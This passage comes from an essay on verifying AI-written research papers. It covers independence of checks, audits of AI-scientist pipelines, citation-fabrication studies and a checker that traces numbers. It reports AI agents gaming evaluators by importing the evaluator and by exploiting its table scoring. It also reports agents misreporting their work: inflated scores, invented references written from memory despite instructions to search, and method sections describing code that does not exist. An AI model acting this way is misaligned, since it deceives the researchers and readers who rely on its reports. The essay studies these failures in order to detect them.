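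In odds form, the rule is that passing the check multiplies the odds of a report being true by the pass rate for true reports divided by the pass rate for false ones. In the second row, the odds start at 80 to 180, and a pass multiplies them by eight. However, the check also wrongly rejects a fifth of the true reports.

The check in the third row adds no information, although it looks strict, because it rejects a fifth of true and false reports alike. The last row is probably closer to what happens when a system checks its own work. In that row, half of the false reports contain ordinary slips, which the checker usually catches. The other half rest on a mistake that the checker shares, such as a misreading of the method, and these pass as often as true reports do.

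A check is separate to the extent that its errors differ from the author's. The checker can use different evidence, work in a different context and have different incentives.

Different evidence is evidence the author did not use or could not alter. In the case of the missing runs, the original plan would have been such evidence. Other examples are a raw log, a scholarly database, a fresh run of the code, and test data that nobody has used. This is the most dependable kind of separation because the evidence can contradict the paper regardless of what the checker believes.

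An agent that has spent ten hours on a project has its plans, excuses and earlier conclusions in its context, which is all the input a model has when it answers. A check in the same session starts from that material. Running the check in a new session that receives only the claim and the files avoids this, though the new session may still share the first agent's habits if it runs on the same model.

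A language model's incentives depend on what its instructions and training reward. If they reward a finished paper, passing a doubtful claim helps the model earn that reward, while rejecting it causes delay. A checker rewarded for finding real faults and penalized for reporting false ones has no such reason to let the claim through. The developer's incentives also matter, since a developer who advertises a pass rate benefits from a lenient check.

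Asking the same model in the same session whether its paper is correct may supply none of these. Repeating the question doesn't help much either. If the second answer always repeats the first one's mistakes, the share of true reports in the example stays at 78 per cent. An independent second check of the same quality would raise it to about 97 per cent, but would leave only 51 of the 80 true reports.

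The objection about better models can be stated more fairly using the same arithmetic. Suppose a better pipeline reports 2 per cent of false hypotheses as true, instead of 20. Then 82 per cent of its reports are true before any check. The check from the second row raises this to 97 per cent, but about half of the reports it rejects are true, compared with about one in eleven with the original pipeline. So a better pipeline needs a more precise checker, and a crude checker may do more harm than good.

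The share of reports that are true also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Cornelio and colleagues expect AI to produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them, and many of these to be formulas that merely fit the data. If 1 per cent of hypotheses are true, 4 per cent of the original pipeline's reports are true. The same check raises this to 24 per cent, which still leaves about three false reports for every true one.

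### Checks inside the pipeline

Another objection is that checking doesn't need a separate stage, because a developer can build it into generation. Cornelio and colleagues describe a program of each kind, both of which search for scientific formulas. AI-Descartes finds formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover, a program that carries out formal logic, to test whether each one follows from known theory. Its successor, AI-Hilbert, uses the theory during the search, so it considers only formulas consistent with both the theory and the data.

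The second arrangement wastes less effort on candidates that are bound to fail. In a longer pipeline, catching an error at step two also avoids having to repeat the eight steps that follow. AI-Hilbert's check is inside the generator but still separate in the sense that matters, because the theory it checks against comes from outside and doesn't change to let a formula pass.

Proof assistants such as Lean give mathematicians an independent check on a model's proofs. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and ordinary software checks each step. The model's errors don't affect how the software checks the proof, so the check is equally reliable during the writing or after it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, since translation can introduce errors.

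Few areas of science allow checks of this kind. According to Cornelio and colleagues, the two formula-finding programs apply only to certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which to derive results, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity conflict. A theorem prover also cannot determine whether a classifier is more robust to wrong labels.

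The objection is therefore right about where a check can be placed, but separation is still needed. The faulty completeness check was also part of the pipeline, and it failed because of the list it used. A check inside the loop is also more exposed to selection, because the pipeline can keep trying until a claim passes. It makes sense to trace numbers and citations during writing, and to check the main findings later on evidence the pipeline has not already worked with.

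### Cheap papers and expensive checks

The economic part of the argument applies to science as a whole as well as to a single pipeline. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, notes that producing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time. This worked as a rough filter, because few people would spend months on something worthless. AI has reduced the effort needed to produce a plausible paper more than the effort needed to check one. The likely result is what Ma calls epistemic pollution, a build-up of papers, reviews and surveys that look legitimate but that nobody can rely on.

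There are signs of this already. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main site for unreviewed papers in the field, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, because AI had made them so quick to write. Ma also cites a finding that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews at a major AI conference, so AI may be reviewing some papers that AI wrote.

Ma doubts that better models will solve the problem. Even if the best systems become very reliable, paper mills (businesses that sell papers to people who need publications) can keep using worse ones as long as journals and employers reward papers that look right. This is a good argument for checks at journals and conferences, but a weaker one for checks in a laboratory that runs its own pipeline and wants correct results.

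Ma's other reason is less convincing. Ma argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas a checker has to examine each paper separately. But a generator also has to write each paper separately, and checking software can run on many papers at once. Ma's stronger point is that an author constructs an argument only once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

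The size of the imbalance depends on the type of check. The 135 papers that Lee and colleagues collected took 1,943 hours to generate and 63 hours to grade, or about 14 hours of generation and 28 minutes of grading per paper. A check that adds about 3 per cent to the time hardly slows research, although this figure leaves out the work of the scientists who helped to write the grading questions.

Rerunning experiments can be expensive. The company SAI, which uses AI to reproduce published results, estimated the cost of fully rerunning 105 prominent papers from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the median was about $8,900 at Google's public prices for computing. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. An honest experiment costs about as much to run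 the first time as it does to rerun. The imbalance is worst for invented results, because a model can make up a number for almost nothing, while a sceptic without the logs has to pay for the whole experiment to show that it is wrong.

Ma's own remedy is for authors to publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper. This is a diagram in which claims, pieces of evidence, assumptions and definitions are separate items joined by labelled links such as "supports" or "contradicts". Much of this structure disappears when researchers turn it into linear prose. They leave out some assumptions, and they may mention a limitation without connecting it to the claims it weakens. Each reviewer then has to work the structure out again.

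In the invented project on mislabelled photographs, the claim that the skipping rule copes better with wrong labels would link to the accuracy figures that support it and to an assumption the paper might never state, that the test labels are correct. A checker could then dispute that assumption without rereading the paper. Ma took the idea from mathematics, where volunteers divide a long proof into small claims so that many people can work on it, and built a prototype for other fields.

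A blueprint reduces the work of checking, but it doesn't make the check separate from the pipeline that produced the research. A pipeline that writes unsupported sentences can also draw unsupported links, and somebody still has to examine the evidence. Ma accepts that deciding how to divide up an argument takes expert judgement, that good divisions vary between fields, and that the result makes inspection easier but doesn't certify anything.

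Checking may still slow discovery by rejecting true findings. In the example, a good check rejected 16 of the 80 true reports. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what happens to a report afterwards. Suppose a laboratory follows up every report it believes. Without the check, it pays for 260 follow-up studies to confirm 80 true findings, or 3.25 studies per finding. With the check, it pays for 82 studies to confirm 64, or about 1.3 per finding, plus the cost of the checks. The check saves money per finding if checking each report costs less than about half as much as a follow-up study.

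False leads waste resources. Cornelio and colleagues say this went on for years after claims, later overturned, about a form of life that used arsenic. But where following up a lead takes few resources and missing a discovery would be a great loss, as in an early search for drug candidates, a laboratory may sensibly prefer a lenient check or none. A rejection also need not be final. If the checker explains what is missing, the author can supply it, and some of the 16 true findings that were rejected will then be accepted.

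### Papers by people fail such checks too

One objection to a separate checking stage is that it holds machine-written papers to a standard that nobody applies to people. Several audits have found many faults in published machine-learning papers written by people.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. One pass of the model listed errors such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and a second pass removed false alarms. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics.

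Most of the mistakes behind the 99.2 per cent figure were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. The checker found a potentially substantive mistake, one that might affect the results or mislead a reader, in 24 per cent of the ICLR papers, 31 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 36 per cent of the TMLR papers. One paper, for example, gave its dataset size as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker caught 60 per cent of the errors they had planted, so it probably missed many real ones too.

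GPT-5 saw only the papers, so it could not tell whether the code matched them. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, checked this for 100 randomly chosen papers. Their tool could retrieve code for 87 of them, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those, mostly missing code and mismatches between the described and actual methods. Only 8 per cent of papers had code that the tool could find for every result it traced. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 per cent of them incorrect. Mismatches between text and code, the most common integrity failure in machine-written papers, are therefore common in human papers too.

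SAI went further and ran the code. It chose the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks, out of nearly 24,000 submissions. The company's system downloaded the code, data and models, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. 机器之心 reports that it completed 105 reproductions. In 34 of them it reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims, and in only 8 more than 80 per cent. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five claims to check. The share of papers with more than 40 per cent of their claims reproduced is therefore either 32 or 37 per cent, depending on which total is used.

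Some of the failures were plainly the authors' fault. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The version its authors released had trained 6.31 per cent, about eight times as many. But four papers depended on AI models that were no longer available, and in other cases SAI stopped experiments early or lacked the hardware to run them. SAI reproduced 28 to 30 per cent of the claims in the median paper, depending on which papers it counted, and 42 to 50 per cent when it excluded experiments it had not run or finished. As 程 stresses, failing to reproduce a result does not prove fraud.

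A larger effort to reproduce papers from the same conference had milder results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, agents had to attempt a reproduction even where no code existed. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 per cent. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so some apparent failures must be due to the people or agents attempting the reproduction.

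If human-written papers at the best conferences also do not match their code, as these audits suggest, a high failure rate among machine-written papers is not in itself evidence that machines do worse. A fair comparison would apply the same checker to both kinds of paper, but the studies here used different tools, definitions and samples.

The faults that audits found in human papers do not weaken the case for checking, because all of those papers had passed peer review. This suggests that peer review, as it works now, would not catch such faults in machine-written papers either. When a check fails, a human author can usually say which run produced a figure. Ma raises the possibility that an AI system writes the prose without having worked out the argument, in which case a checker would have nobody to ask and only the files to examine.

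The volume of papers also matters. FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If a system that fast made potentially substantive mistakes in 31 per cent of its papers, the same rate as in NeurIPS papers, it would still add about 31 such papers to the literature in under ten days.

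## Checking a finished paper against its code, scores and references

A post-hoc audit checks a finished paper and the files submitted with it. Because auditors need nothing else, they can apply the same procedure to papers from any pipeline and compare the results. In May 2026, Meng and colleagues at Google published such a procedure, the Chain-of-Evidence Integrity Audit, and used it on 75 machine-written papers.

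### The four checks

The audit suits research in which an official scoring program, the evaluator, measures how well a system's submitted program does. Software first sorts each submission into a standard bundle containing the paper, the solution code and the bibliography. Four checks then run separately on the bundle.

The score check compares the paper's headline score with what the code achieves. A language model finds the score in the paper, and the auditors run the submitted program through the evaluator five times. Some evaluators give a slightly different score on each run, so the permitted gap depends on how much the runs vary:

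tolerance = max(1%, 3σ/|mean|)

Here the mean is the average of the five runs' scores, and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 200 and the paper reports 203, a gap of 1.5 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.5, 3σ is only 0.75 per cent of the mean, so the tolerance is the 1 per cent minimum and the paper fails. If the standard deviation is 2, the tolerance is 3 per cent and the paper passes.

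The rules check looks for code that earns its score illegitimately, for example by storing the answers to known test cases or exploiting the way the evaluator calculates the score. A language model reads the code alongside the evaluator and the task description five times, and the audit flags the paper if the model finds a violation in at least three of those readings.

The reference check looks up each bibliography entry in four scholarly databases (Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and Crossref) by its title and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. A language model then compares the whole entry with the records found, to catch fabrications such as a real DOI attached to an invented description. An entry that matches no record counts as hallucinated, meaning that a model made it up.

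For the method check, a model compares the paper's method section with the code several times. The paper fails only if the model concludes in most of these readings that the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

People reviewed every paper and reference that the score, rules and reference checks flagged, and removed a few false alarms. They reviewed only a sample of the method check's verdicts, so the published figures for that check come from the model's votes.

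### Results for five systems

Meng and colleagues audited five systems. One was their own, ScientistOne, which records the evidence for each claim as it writes. The others were four open-source pipelines, The AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as sending data between cloud providers at the lowest cost or scheduling database transactions so that they finish sooner. The score check covers only four of the problems because the fifth problem's score includes running time, which depends on the hardware.

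| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Hallucinated references | Papers whose method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

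Meng and Pfister (2026) report in *Science One Framework*, Google's public account of the work, that their system led on all four checks, though it tied for first on two. On the score check, it passed one more paper than DeepScientist, and a system that fails on one paper in five would still pass all 12 papers about 7 per cent of the time.

A good result on one check does not predict a good result on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, yet a fifth of its references were hallucinated and two-thirds of its papers described the wrong algorithm. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311 on the transaction problem, about 3 per cent above the re-run average of 3,214 and just outside the tolerance. The paper credits this score to a fast way of estimating costs without running the full simulator, but the submitted code contains no such estimate and runs the simulator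 every time.

### Where the failures came from

The AI Scientist-v2 failed the score check seven times. In four of these cases, the drafting model had received results from every stage of the search and picked a score from a different experiment than the one that produced the final solution. In one paper, the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a real result from an ablation. One of the four papers reported a score 4.7 per cent too low, so the errors did not always make the results look better.

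Other failures came more from packaging than from false reporting. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs failed when the auditors ran them alone because they needed helper files that were not in the submission. In two papers by The AI Scientist-v2, a switch in the code turned off a tuning step during the re-run. One paper's program scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it.

A few errors were much larger. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported an internal quantity as the official score, giving 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper was consistent throughout, so a reviewer with only the text would have had little reason to object. A DeepScientist paper treated a cost as a benefit, which made the most expensive option look like the best.

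Including the problem left out of the table, people confirmed 22 score errors. Thirteen were simple differences in value, and in nine of those the re-run score was within 5 per cent of the reported one. All nine reported scores were better than the re-run scores. Random variation would normally make some of them worse, so a likely explanation is that the systems reported their luckier runs.

The hallucinated references have a simpler cause. DeepScientist's writing agent was instructed to search scholarly databases and had the tools to do so, but the logs of all 15 papers contain no searches. The agent wrote every reference from memory. AI-Researcher also relied on memory, and it attributed a 2022 conference paper to "Doe, John et al." ScientistOne and The AI Scientist-v2 take their references from database searches, and neither had a hallucinated one. AutoResearchClaw's three cases were the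 same entry in three papers. The entry came from a hand-compiled list that gave a real 2013 paper the wrong title.

AutoResearchClaw scored low on the method check because of its design. It writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23, but the writing agent is not given any account of how the code works. The agent has to write the method section from descriptions of the experiments, and it invents names and mechanisms to fill the gaps. In AI-Researcher's mismatches, the paper usually described a more sophisticated procedure than the code carried out.

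ScientistOne's one failure was of the same kind. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. In their public account, Meng and Pfister use that phrase as an example of what the rival systems got wrong. The phrase appeared in both an AI-Researcher paper and ScientistOne's paper.

### How far to trust the comparison

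Google's researchers designed the audit, built ScientistOne, the system that came first, and adapted the competitors to the tasks. They made some effort to be fair, such as giving every system the same model and allowing AutoResearchClaw nearly seven times its usual number of attempts. But they built ScientistOne to meet the standard that the audit measures, and before writing a paper it discards solutions flagged for breaking the rules. Its results show that a developer can design a system to pass these checks. An audit by an outside group would be better evidence that its papers are more reliable in general.

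The AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for the tasks. It is designed to train machine-learning models, and most of its first runs did that instead of solving the problem, until the researchers rewrote its instructions. One remaining instruction encouraged it to try many settings at once, so it imported the evaluator into its own code and tuned against it, which broke the rules in ten papers. The researchers also replaced the step that picks the final program but did not regenerate the papers, so in all 15 runs the paper describes a different algorithm from the one in the replacement program. Meng and colleagues advise leaving this system out of comparisons on rules and method. They still regard its score results as valid, but these also seem doubtful if the auditors re-ran a program that the paper did not describe.

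The vote on rule-breaking missed at least two violations. One task is to arrange a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation. The evaluator checks the number of rows and characters but not whether values stay in their columns, so a program can raise its score by moving them into the wrong ones, even though this ruins the table. The audit caught this exploit in an AI-Researcher paper but missed it in a DeepScientist paper, where two of five readings flagged it, and in a ScientistOne paper, where only one did. The results table counts both of those papers as clean. The method check also labelled parts of the code behind three AutoResearchClaw papers as gaming the evaluator, although the rules check cleared all 15 of that system's papers.

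Voting helps only when a single reading is usually right. If five independent readings each have an 80 per cent chance of spotting an exploit, a vote of three out of five catches it 94 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, the vote catches it only 32 per cent of the time. The readings here were probably not independent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro produced them all and had also written the code and the papers. Sending every paper with at least one flag to a person would have added five papers from AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and ScientistOne.

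Meng and colleagues did not measure how many faults the audit misses, and they expect the true failure rates to be higher than reported. The score check covers one headline number per paper, so an error elsewhere in the results would go unnoticed. None of the checks examines whether the conclusions follow from the results.

Models can miss many of the discrepancies between a paper and its code. *SciCoQA* (2026) collects three types of real discrepancy: the code does something different from the paper, the code lacks a step that the paper describes, or the paper omits an important step in the code. It leaves out ordinary bugs. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models in the original study found only 46 per cent of the real discrepancies. In *Dude*'s own test on the same collection, GPT-5.4 found 58.7 per cent, and 91.5 per cent of its reports were correct.

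Models miss some discrepancies partly because they tend to take a statement from the paper and look for the matching code, so they overlook steps that appear only in the code. When Liu and colleagues added agents that worked from the code to the paper, the share of discrepancies found rose to 75 per cent, but the share of reports that were correct fell to 74 per cent. Some agents inferred details that were not in a general description, then objected that the code did something else. Others reported trivial omissions, such as set-up code that no paper would mention. Google's method check looks only for fundamentally different algorithms, which should be easier to spot than a changed formula. It may therefore miss fewer of them, but a pass does not rule out smaller discrepancies.

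### Whether a cited work exists

The available tools for looking up references make many mistakes, even though this sounds like the easiest of the four checks to automate. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors and DOIs, and works they could not trace.

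| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools often misread references in PDF files, and their databases do not cover every real publication. A newer tool catches fabrications much better. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that its system, CiteTracer, flagged 796 of 807 fabricated citations from papers that ICLR 2026 had rejected without review. Every citation in that set was fabricated, so the result does not show how often CiteTracer wrongly flags real citations.

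False alarms from citation-checking software can make citations to nonexistent papers seem more common than they are. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms" that led to no publication. In November its author withdrew the finding. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that a reader's question prompted a second check, which found that the figure came mostly from errors in the auditing software.

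The original audit extracted its references from the text of PDF files. When the extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the software treated the next words as part of the DOI, failed to find it and recorded it as invented. It also counted fragments of tables and captions as references to untraceable works. It recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and kept "not found" separate from "could not be checked". Software verified most of the 9,281 references, and 326 doubtful ones went to manual review. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25 per cent). None of the 939 original phantoms was among them. Software confirmed 652 of the phantoms as real works, and another 208 matched no reference in the source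 files. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

Fabricated references are so rare in these surveys that even a sensitive tool would produce mostly false alarms. If RefChecker performed as it did in Badalova and Mayr's small test, it would catch about 13 fabricated references and wrongly flag more than 4,500 sound ones.

The real fabrications were also hard to recognise. Nine were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One entry cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct identifier but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that only looks up the identifier would confirm this reference. Comparing the cited authors with the database record exposed two of the nine, and someone had to read the entries to find the rest. İlter reviewed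 verdicts drafted with the help of an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently.

Google's reference check avoids some of these problems because it works directly from the bibliography and people reviewed its flags. But the count still depends on the definition of a fabrication. İlter would probably have classed AutoResearchClaw's mistitled paper as a real work with altered details, which would lower that system's count of hallucinated references from three to zero.

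### Fabricated references in published research

The largest count of confirmed cases comes from medicine. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* on 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published since January 2023. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works, the team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of those papers.

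The share of PubMed-indexed papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the study began after an AI tool inserted a false reference into a commentary. Topaz missed it despite checking every citation, and a journal editor caught it. Literature reviews, which clinical guidelines draw on, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. The timing of the increase in fabricated references fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Topaz stressed that the study does not establish the cause and that paper mills may also contribute.

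The audit looked for references whose identifier did not match the cited details and whose title was missing from the main databases. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91 per cent after human checks. According to Practical Neurology, the validation estimated precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system missed. The audit did not cover references without a usable identifier.

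A broader method gives a much higher figure. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in papers from four repositories. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over the failure rate from before language models were widely used. By August 2025 the increase was 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* study used, and 0.39 per cent on arXiv. The researchers estimate that the four repositories gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

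The *Lancet* study found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about 0.015 per cent of references if the average number per paper stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is nearly 20 times higher. Their method includes references without identifiers, which the *Lancet* audit could not assess, so the *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. However, their method cannot identify which individual references are false, and it assumes that ordinary matching errors have not become more common.

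Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there. Both studies still found far lower rates in published papers than the 21 per cent in DeepScientist's bibliographies.

### Whether the cited work supports the claim

Google's reference check does not test whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for. Meng and colleagues describe this kind of check as an open problem. It requires finding the relevant part of the cited paper and comparing it with the sentence that cites it.

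*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a cited paper supports a claim in two stages. The system first finds the paper's abstract and asks GPT-5.4 whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or contains too little information. If the answer is "supports" or "contradicts", the check ends. Otherwise the system looks for the full text, divides it into long passages and selects up to two that are closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4, an older model, then gives the final verdict from those passages.

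The choice of models takes advantage of the fact that they tend to make different errors. In tests using abstracts alone, GPT-5.4 answered "too little information" for 33 per cent of the claims that the abstract did support. That would be a serious weakness in a final judge, but here it only means that the claim is checked against the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred the other way, accepting 34 per cent of the claims for which the abstract contained too little information. GPT-4 was the most balanced of the four models tested.

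The system classified 86.7 per cent of claims correctly (its micro-F1 score), compared with 82.2 per cent for the best model using only abstracts. The abstract was enough to decide 67 per cent of cases. Reading more did not always help, since GPT-4 did slightly worse when it handled both stages than when it used the abstract alone.

The test set had only 91 claims, so the improvement over the best abstract-only model amounts to about four claims. GPT-3.5 had produced the contradicted claims by negating real citation sentences, and a direct negation is probably easier to catch than a citation that slightly overstates a result. The system could not obtain the full text of about a fifth of the papers cited in the collection. A mistaken "supports" in the first stage is final, so a claim that leaves out an important condition can pass if the abstract leaves it out too.

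## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

Google's audit checks one headline score per paper, but a machine-written paper can easily contain a hundred other numbers. Searching the agent's files for each one is an unreliable check, because the files from a long project contain so many numbers that a wrong one usually appears in them too.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. They could look for the source of each number because the benchmark includes every agent's working files. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave the same value for the same experiment, metric and model. Another 47 appeared in the files only as results for a different experiment,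 metric or model, and six did not appear at all.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81 per cent. Their examples show several kinds of mix-up.

| What the paper reports | What the value is in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
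| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline it was compared with |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for one seed |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The result of a different condition |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The first four rows look like copying mistakes by an agent that had done the work. A developer could prevent most of these mistakes by having software, rather than the agent, copy values from the result files.

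The last row is less clear. The agent may have picked up the timing by mistake, or it may have invented 1.57, which then happened to match. Such coincidences are common. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88 per cent of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would probably match something too, and the annotators would then have counted it as misattributed. So the true share of invented numbers may be higher than the six missing ones suggest. But not all of those six were invented. Some came from earlier publications, and others may be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

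A plain search for the value accepted 87 per cent of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95 per cent in the other. These rates are high partly by definition, because a misattributed number has to be in the files. The altered numbers are a fairer test, and a second team got similar results with them. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) traced numbers in papers based on ten code repositories, each with between 3,217 and 579,052 stored values. Its search also required the stored value's label to share a word with the text around the number. It found a match for 94.8 per cent of the real numbers and 91.2 per cent of the altered ones.

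### The checker, step by step

A useful check must therefore establish that the stored value is the result the sentence describes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposed that agents record a link from each claim to its evidence as they work. If a paper claimed a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the logged gain was smaller, a reviewer could find the contradiction by querying these records. The proposal described this check but did not implement it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a check that works on the files agents already leave behind. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

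1. The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source text. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, and values with one significant digit, which match too many things. Each remaining number is a claim *c*, with a printed value *v* and *d* decimal places. *C* is the set of content words around it, taken from the nearest 160 characters or, in a table, from the row label, column header and caption.

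2. It indexes the numbers in result files and logs, leaving out code, notes and copies of the paper. Each one is an entry *e*, with a stored value *u*. *E* is the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path. The checker sets aside entries from long lists and large data tables, because a paper rarely quotes a summary result from raw data.

3. It looks for entries that agree with the claim at the printed precision:

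   |λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

   Here λ is 1. For percentages the checker also tries λ = 100, so that 8.04 per cent matches a stored 0.0804.

4. It scores how well the context of each matching entry fits the context of the claim:

   s(c, e) = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

   |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two contexts share, |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together, and |C| is the number in the claim's context. The claim's score, S(c), is the highest score of any matching entry.

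5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one in the same context:

   v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10

   It then calculates how the real value ranks among them:

   p(c) = (1 + n) / (1 + K)

   *K* is the number of decoys and *n* is the number that score at least as high as the real value.

6. It returns one of three verdicts. The claim is certified if S(c) is at least 0.12 and p(c) is at most 0.1. It is untraced if no entry matched, apart from the bulk data set aside in step 2. Otherwise it is unattributed, meaning that the value is in the files but the checker cannot tell whether it is the right result.

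The decoys protect against coincidental matches, since a false value could easily match a well-labelled result in a file full of similar results with similar labels. If the real value beats all ten decoys, p(c) is 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one decoy ties with it, p(c) rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the claim fails.

Suppose the invented paper on mislabelled photographs contains the sentence "The skipping rule reaches 91.2 per cent accuracy on the test photographs", and the checker keeps the words "skipping", "rule", "reaches", "accuracy", "test" and "photographs". An entry of 0.9118 with the label "results, skipping, rule, test, accuracy" shares four of these words. The two contexts contain seven distinct words in total, so the score is 4/√(7 × 6), or 0.62.

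Suppose the only match is 0.9121, labeled "results, standard, train, accuracy". This is the rival method's accuracy on its training data, so the paper is wrong. The two contexts contain nine different words, and only "accuracy" appears in both, but the score is 1/√(9 × 6), or 0.14, which is above the threshold. The checker would wrongly certify the claim unless a decoy scored as high. Real contexts tend to be longer, which lowers the score for a single shared word, but some misattributed numbers can still get through.

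### Two numbers from the benchmark

One physics paper in the sample reports that the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It differs from the printed value by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005, and scores 0.38. The decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 and none scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. The human label was "traceable".

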